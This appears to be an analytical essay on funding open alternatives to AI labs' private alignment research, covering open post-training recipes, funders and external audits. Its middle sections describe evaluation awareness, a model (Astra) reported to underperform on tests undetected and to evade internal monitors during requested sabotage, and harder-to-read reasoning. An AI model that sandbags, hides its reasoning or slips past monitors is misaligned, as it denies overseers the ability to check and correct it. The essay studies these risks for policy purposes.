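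Olmo is well behind the best closed models. Olmo 3.1 Think solved about 78% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, a maths competition for American school students, while OpenAI had reported 94.6% for GPT-5 four months earlier. Each developer ran its own tests, so the comparison is rough. Ai2's previous generation also trailed. *OLMo 2* describes its 32-billion-parameter model, released in March 2025, as the first fully open one to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks. OpenAI had released GPT-4o mini, its small, cheap model, eight months earlier.

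The gap may not come from post-training. In early 2025 Ai2 applied its Tülu 3 post-training recipe to Meta's largest open-weight model, with 405 billion parameters, and reported results similar to those of GPT-4o. The better base model seems to account for most of the difference. But no lab has published a test of its private post-training on the same base model, so nobody can tell how much that would add.

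### How much of the recipe is alignment

Most of the recipe is meant to improve capabilities. Ai2 lists maths, coding, instruction following and general conversation as the main targets of its new data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown for Instruct, in which four maths datasets supply about 270,000 of the 2.1 million SFT examples.

The data most clearly related to alignment are examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests and resist jailbreaks. In Tülu 3, whose datasets Olmo 3 partly reuses, these made up about 111,000 of 939,000 SFT examples, or 12%. Chat and instruction-following data are harder to classify, because a model that follows a user's instructions precisely is both better aligned with that user and a better product. This overlap helps explain why labs treat post-training as a trade secret even when some of it would be useful for safety.

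The recipe has much less on the failures that worry alignment researchers most, such as deception and power seeking, but it is still useful for studying them. Chen and colleagues tried to fix social bias and the concealing of uncertainty in Olmo 3. *Alignment Pretraining* used the recipe's first two post-training stages to study whether text about AI in a model's early training affects its later alignment. *WildTrace* (2026) reran all three stages to test methods for detecting what a model had trained on. None of these researchers could have done this work with a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

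### Who pays for open alignment research

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its commitments for technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (mostly recruiting and training people) rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Grants from its technical AI safety team, a narrower category, totaled more than $150 million in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

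The Alignment Project is a joint fund led by the British government's AI Security Institute, which launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million and later raised the total to £27 million. It gives up to £1 million to each project and supported more than 60 projects in its first round, with an average grant of about £450,000.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
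| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | About $250 million, estimated | AI safety, and also biosecurity and cybersecurity |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | About $20 million, estimated | Mostly academic research |
| The Alignment Project | Over £15 million at launch | Total raised to £27 million | Alignment research in many disciplines |

The figures for Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and for the OpenAI Foundation come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which describes many of its numbers as best guesses. The estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is especially weak because it is based on $130 million of grants announced so far and the foundation's plan to give $1 billion across all its causes. The bulletin also puts Coefficient's 2025 spending at $400 million, about $50 million more than Coefficient's own figure.

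Adding up the rows would count some money twice, because Schmidt Sciences helps pay for the Alignment Project. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the project's funding. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company's promise that its money won't influence which projects are funded. Labs also support open work through fellowships, published code and gifts to open-source security, but they don't publish a total.

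Very little of this money pays for an open version of something a lab already has. Business Today reports that the Alignment Project covers fields such as economics, game theory and cryptography. OpenAI justified funding it by arguing that outsiders can explore ideas that don't fit any one company's plans. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who warned about undetected errors. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* invites applications from theorists who want to move quickly and engineers who want more rigour. Coefficient also recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned.

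These grants may be better value than copying a lab's work, but they don't fund open versions of it. Ai2's post-training recipe is the closest match to an open alternative, and its $152 million came from a science agency and a chip company that wanted open models for research.

### What one lab spends

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). That is about $49 million a day, so the whole first round of the Alignment Project, worth around $36 million, would have covered less than 18 hours of this spending.

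This comparison is not very informative, because much of the computing serves customers, and the reported figures don't separate that use from research or show how much of the research concerns alignment. If alignment took 1% of the computing, it would cost about $180 million a year, slightly more than the $150 million that Coefficient's technical team gave in 2025. At 5%, it would cost nearly $900 million, close to everything Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Both percentages are made up, and the estimates exclude salaries. But they suggest that philanthropic funding for AI safety could already be as large as one lab's spending on alignment, even though it is a tiny fraction of the lab's total budget.

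Much of that funding also depends on the labs' success. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, says that two companies' share listings could lead to a further $40 billion a year in giving, though this figure is speculative. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, already have much of their wealth invested in AI. A crash in AI companies' value could therefore cut the budgets for open and private alignment research at the same time.

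## Testing the analogy to alignment premise by premise

The genome, drug-target and software cases might seem a good reason to pay for open versions of the labs' private alignment research, because open results were useful in all three. But that argument assumes that alignment research resembles the earlier cases in six ways:

1. The result is finite, and other people can check it.
2. A funder can buy what it takes to produce the result.
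3. The result stays valid long enough to matter.
4. Others can use it without the company's help.
5. The people whose conduct matters have a reason to use it.
6. Publishing it does no net harm.

The Human Genome Project met all six conditions, but the open-source security funds don't meet all of them, because security work is never finished and publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Their grants have still paid for useful repairs, so a project can deserve money without meeting every condition.

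### Calls for a CERN or a Manhattan Project

People who want a large public effort on AI usually compare it to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member countries share the cost of expensive accelerators. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the call for a "CERN for AI" to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wanted an international laboratory that would share its results globally. His proposal concerned AI research in general, as does *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), which cites the Human Genome Project as evidence that big public investments pay off.

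Later proposals focus more on safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an AI Safety Project with its own computing power, leading experts and access to companies' models. *A+AI* (2024) suggests starting small but calls for a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which employed about 40,500 people at its peak, not counting construction workers. *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment* proposes an institute with hundreds or thousands of staff. Crowding out would be part of its purpose, because hiring top people away from the leading companies would slow risky research.

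Some of these plans have little to do with open alternatives. *Taking control* (2023) proposes giving a single international institution an exclusive mandate for critical frontier research, replacing private research by law. *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, supports a European version partly to strengthen Europe's technology industry. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes a "CERN for Frontier AI", which would train the most capable models, from a "CERN for AI Safety", which would produce knowledge about controlling them as a public good. Only the safety version resembles the cases in genetics and software.

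Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, wants a coalition of companies and countries to work together first on security and safety, and later to build very capable AI jointly. He argues that the best safety engineer in the world currently helps only one project, which may not be the leading one. He thinks the main obstacle is that nobody has a detailed plan that suits the interests of companies and governments. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, seems sympathetic. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) quotes him saying at Davos that he had always hoped for scientific collaboration as AI approached human-level general ability.

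*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues against all this. It predicts that the politically realistic version of a CERN for AI would be a new lab that tries to catch up with the leaders, which would do little for safety. It mainly argues that AI safety lacks enforcement and political will more than research, so governments should agree on binding limits and then create an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

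*Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) urges agencies that fund AI safety to learn from the genome project's research programme on ethical, legal and social questions, which many people thought had affected neither policy nor the technical work. The genome project therefore offers funders of AI safety an example of failure as well as success.

### Checking a genome and checking a model

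A DNA sequence is finite, and anyone with a sample and a sequencing machine can check it. Celera's scientists could estimate how often pieces of the public draft were in the wrong order. A claim that a model is aligned is much harder to check because it covers everything the model might do, including in situations nobody has thought of.

Testers can only try a sample of situations, and a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why testing a finished model from outside is not enough. Apollo tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, so it would benefit from better access, but an invented example shows why the problem is serious.

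Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks, and testers run 500 tests on it. If it misbehaves at the same rate in tests, the chance that they see no misbehaviour is $0.99^{500}$, which is less than 1%. If it instead recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 0.1% of all the tests, and the chance of a clean result rises to $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. Running 5,000 tests would bring that chance back below 1%, but more tests won't help if the model recognises every one.

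OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) shows how hard it can be to interpret a good result. It covers GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring. The number of flags alone therefore can't show whether Astra behaved better, hid its misbehaviour better or did some of each. Better behaviour is more likely, since the evidence of concealment comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing.

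Fortunately, much alignment research makes smaller claims. A training method either raises a model's score on a given benchmark or it doesn't, and outsiders can repeat the experiment, as they can with most of Chen and colleagues' work on automated researchers. Evaluators can also divide a large claim into smaller ones. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess at OpenAI:

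- Training did not reward models for working against their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The claims about training and internal use depend on records of what happened, so a model that behaves well only in tests would be less of a problem for checking them. But even if Apollo found good evidence for all four claims, the model could still do something harmful by mistake.

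The proposal most like a genome project concerns the brain rather than AI models. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, by Marblestone and Payne, calls for the American government to fund an open connectome, a map of the connections between brain cells. It argues that companies are unlikely to pay for one because it is a public good. A connectome would be finite and other laboratories could check it, but how much it would help align AI systems is uncertain. Funders who insist on results as clear-cut as a DNA sequence may end up paying for research only distantly related to alignment.

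### Compute, people and unreleased models

A funder with enough money could hire sequencing centres, chemists and software engineers. Computing power is also for sale, but the leading labs buy enormous amounts of it. Pierre Baldi says that computing centres shared by universities, with budgets of $10 million to $100 million, would be at least 100 times too small, which implies a budget of at least $1 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic spent close to the upper figure on computing and infrastructure in half a year.

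Baldi is discussing scientific AI research in general. A lot of alignment research needs far less computing because researchers can do it on small models, as Chen and colleagues did. A funder needs a budget on the scale Baldi discusses only to train a frontier model or to study something that appears only in the largest models.

Hiring may be harder. CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* warns that a public project could easily lose the competition for skilled people. It suggests appointing well-known researchers who will attract others, as Britain's AI institute did with Geoffrey Irving. He now leads Resolution with funding from Coefficient Giving, so philanthropy can evidently attract people like him too.

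Access to labs' unreleased models is the hardest input to buy. Researchers could instead use open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compares them on an index that combines many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, which Google's closed model Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

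The true lag is probably longer. *How far behind are open models*, from the WeirdML benchmark team, used results from 17 benchmarks to measure the time between a closed model first reaching a given score and an open model matching it. The lag was roughly four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months on private ones. The paper suggests that developers of open models train towards public benchmarks, sometimes without meaning to. The private results have problems too, because outside companies often run the open models for these tests and may not run them perfectly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October 2026.

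All of these estimates compare released models, but labs use their newest models internally before selling them. Outsiders are therefore further behind the models that worry a lab most than the estimates suggest. Open-weight models are also trained differently, so a failure caused by one lab's methods might never appear in them. Still, a model that matches last year's frontier is good enough for studying many kinds of deception and for testing most tools.

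The other option is to send researchers into the labs. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public, but it can't veto the findings.

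OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Each will investigate particular questions, and Apollo is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but is giving them much less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

These agreements are of limited help to a funder. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially, so a foundation could do a lot of good by paying their salaries. But the company still decides which evaluators to admit and what they may see, whereas the Wellcome Trust didn't need Celera's approval to pay for sequencing.

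### How long a result stays valid

Biologists still use the human sequence that the public project finished in 2003, though scientists have since filled its gaps. Protein structures also stay useful. Alignment results can become outdated much faster because AI labs keep changing how they build and train models.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read this "chain of thought" for signs of deception. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-signed a mid-2025 paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". In September 2026 OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, with more control over its written reasoning and less incriminating information in it. When OpenAI asked Astra to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it sometimes evaded the internal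 monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and it thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Part of the concern is about design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly so the model can do more reasoning before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the idea and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

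If a funder had commissioned open tools for reading models' reasoning in mid-2025 and received them a year later, it would have had them for only about two months before Astra appeared. The tools would still have been useful, since OpenAI still monitors Astra's reasoning and people still use older models. But they would probably have missed more on Astra than on the models their developers had tested them on.

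UK AISI, which leads the Alignment Project, accepts that methods for today's models may not work on tomorrow's, and gives this as a reason to fund more research. OpenAI made a similar argument when it contributed to the project: it wanted outsiders to do foundational work that would still matter if today's main methods failed. This is a good reason to fund new ideas, but it weakens the case for copying the methods a lab uses now.

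A funder who wants to copy them could also budget for upkeep, as Alpha-Omega does when it pays for security staff. Alternatively, the labs could agree to keep their models easy to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for this. If that work succeeded, open monitoring tools would stay useful for longer, so funding it might do more good than funding better tools.

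### Using a method without the lab

Once a gene was in GenBank, biologists needed nothing from Celera to study it. An open alignment method gives outsiders less independence, because they need a model to use it on. Anyone can try the method on an open-weight model, but only OpenAI can retrain Astra with it.

Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. For instance, a lab needs to know whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model, and someone has to act when a monitor raises an alarm. Publishing a better monitor doesn't help much if the lab doesn't install it.

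But the leading labs aren't the only developers who need alignment research. Companies that release open-weight models, and the many others that adapt them, can use an open method without asking permission. This group becomes more important as the lag gets shorter. If the estimates are right, within a year anyone will be able to download a model with most of today's frontier abilities, and the people who adapt it will need safety methods they can obtain.

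The law is probably less of an obstacle than it was in genetics, because labs seem to protect most of their private alignment work by keeping it secret rather than patenting it.

### Why a lab would adopt it

A drug company that used a free protein structure improved its chances of finding a profitable drug, so nobody had to persuade it to use one. But a lab that adopts a safety method may end up with a slower or less capable model. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) argues that a huge variety of developers must adopt alignment methods, and that they are likely to do so only if the methods add little to the cost of training and barely reduce performance. Researchers call this extra cost the alignment tax.

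Labs do pay some of this cost voluntarily. OpenAI says it monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misaligned behaviour, at "significant compute cost", but doesn't say how much. But the looped design reported in Astra shows why competition can discourage labs from paying it, since a more efficient model is attractive even if it's harder to monitor.

An open version can lower only part of the alignment tax. Suppose an accident at either of two labs would cost each of them $10 billion, because customers and governments would blame the whole industry. A safety method costs each lab that uses it $150 million a year and reduces the chance of an accident there by one percentage point. When one lab adopts the method, each lab's expected losses fall by $100 million. Together they gain more than the method costs, but the lab that pays for it loses $50 million, so neither adopts it,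 just as neither Bob nor Sally would pay for the radio station.

| How the $150 million is divided | Cost with a free open version | Benefit to the lab that adopts it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million for development, $50 million for running it | $50 million | $100 million | Adopts |
| $30 million for development, $120 million for running it | $120 million | $100 million | Stays out |

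The numbers are made up, but they illustrate why a funder should look at where a lab's costs come from. An open alternative saves the lab the cost of research. If most of the cost is extra computing every time somebody uses the model, giving away the research won't persuade the lab to adopt the method. The funder would do better to pay for a method that is cheaper to run.

Government rules could give labs a stronger reason to use free alignment methods. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the head of Anthropic has called for mandatory outside testing in four areas, including loss of control over AI systems. Under his proposal, a government agency could block models that posed unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. Labs would then need methods that helped their models pass the tests, and free ones would be an obvious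 choice.

This also answers part of the argument in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. Enforcement may well be scarcer than research, but an inspector needs tests that work, and evaluation awareness makes it doubtful that today's tests do. Research on better tests would therefore make enforcement more useful. Enforcement also makes research more useful, because research can have very little effect if nobody with authority has to take notice of it, as the genome project's ethics programme showed.

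Labs' incentives also vary a lot between kinds of alignment research. Customers notice when a model ignores instructions or invents facts, so labs will use methods that fix this. Hardly any customer can tell whether a model would deceive its developers under unusual circumstances. A funder can therefore expect the least help from the market on the problems alignment researchers consider most important.

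### Whether publishing does harm

Some alignment research could do more harm than the human genome, which was useful to many people and dangerous to very few. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes the model more useful to someone with bad intentions and may speed up AI development in general. A detailed description of a safeguard can help people get around it.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't received them yet. An account of how one lab repaired a weakness in its model might similarly reveal that weakness to people who want to attack models that still have it.

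*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) warns that joint safety projects could spread technology that people can also use for harm, and might give leading labs less reason to do their own safety research. To reduce these risks, it suggests involving the labs' safety researchers, for example through joint appointments, and setting strict rules on membership and information security. These precautions are sensible, but strict membership rules would make a public good more like a club good.

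Crowding out is probably a minor risk for research that makes models easier to sell, because labs will want to stay ahead of any free version. It's more plausible for research on deception, which brings in little money. A lab under pressure to cut costs could cite outside work as a reason to shrink its own team, even though outsiders can't run the same experiments on its models. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

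Some private research should stay private. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Only the danger to the public is a good reason not to fund an open alternative. Outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies, and the labs have an incentive to describe trade secrets as safety risks. METR's right to dispute redactions in public is a useful check on that incentive.

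A funder can reduce the risk by deciding item by item what to release. Releasing general findings and tools for studying a model's internals is likely to do more good than harm. The funder might share details of working safeguards only with people who need them, as Akrites does with unpatched flaws. Brundage suggests dividing sensitive knowledge among different teams so that no single leak reveals everything, but he worries that too much of this would make it hard for outsiders to trust a joint project.

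### Where alignment is the easier case

In some ways an open alternative has better prospects in alignment than it had in genetics. Labs already publish many of their ideas, so outsiders often know what to try and roughly how well it works. The groups that rebuilt AlphaFold 3 had the same advantage.

Repeating a method can also be cheap. By one rough estimate, the computing for Olmo 3's post-training cost less than 1% as much as a year's work on the draft genome. At that price, a funder can afford to copy a lot of work that turns out to be useless. It could even pay two groups to try the same method independently to check whether a published result can be reproduced.

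Labs may also want their rivals to succeed at safety. Celera lost customers when the public project released a gene, but Anthropic doesn't lose any when someone discovers how to stop OpenAI's models from deceiving people. It may gain, since a serious accident at one lab could bring restrictions on all of them.

This common interest has limits. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the same information can be crucial intellectual property and also relevant to a model's risks. Labs will therefore probably cooperate most on alignment research that doesn't reveal how they improve their models.

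### An open recipe and an audit

A funder could pay today for an open post-training recipe or an alignment audit of an unreleased model, but the two differ greatly in how well they meet the six conditions.

| Condition | Open post-training recipe | Audit of an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Finite and checkable | Yes, by rerunning it | Partly, and readers may not see the evidence |
| Inputs for sale | Mostly | Only if the lab agrees |
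| Valid long enough | Probably, with regular updates | For the version examined |
| Usable without the lab | Yes, on an open-weight model | The findings are, but the lab must fix any problem |
| Reason to use it | Strong where it improves the product | Weak for the lab unless customers or governments insist |
| No net harm | Probably, though it can raise capability | Probably, with careful redactions |

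A funder could pay for the next version of a recipe like Olmo 3's without permission from any lab, as long as a good open-weight model was still available to generate examples. Developers would want to use the recipe because it makes models better at maths, coding and following instructions.

The recipe's weakness is that only a small part of it is about safety, and developers who want a model that never refuses can leave that part out. The added harm is probably small, since people can already retrain open-weight models to remove refusals. But a funder who cares about deception or power seeking could spend a lot on post-training and get mostly a more capable model. It would do better to pay for the missing parts, such as training data and tests for those failures, and leave companies to pay for maths training.

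The audit addresses dangerous behaviour much more directly. For its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can test versions of the model saved during training, examine records from OpenAI's monitors, and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. No outsider could learn as much from a model's public release, let alone from an open-weight model.

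The published result will still be much less open than a genome. Under Apollo's agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Readers will therefore often have to trust Apollo's judgement, whereas anyone who doubted the public genome could sequence the DNA again.

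An audit also doesn't stay valid for long, because further training can change the model. The methods may stay useful for longer, and publishing them would help other evaluators, but it might also help future models recognise the tests. A funder should therefore expect to pay for repeated audits, as with software security, and to keep some of the tests private.

The results of an audit don't always become public. Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and those at the lowest level need its approval before they publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August risk report, is currently at that level. If a foundation paid for an audit on those terms, the public might never see the result, so the foundation should secure the right to publish before committing any money.
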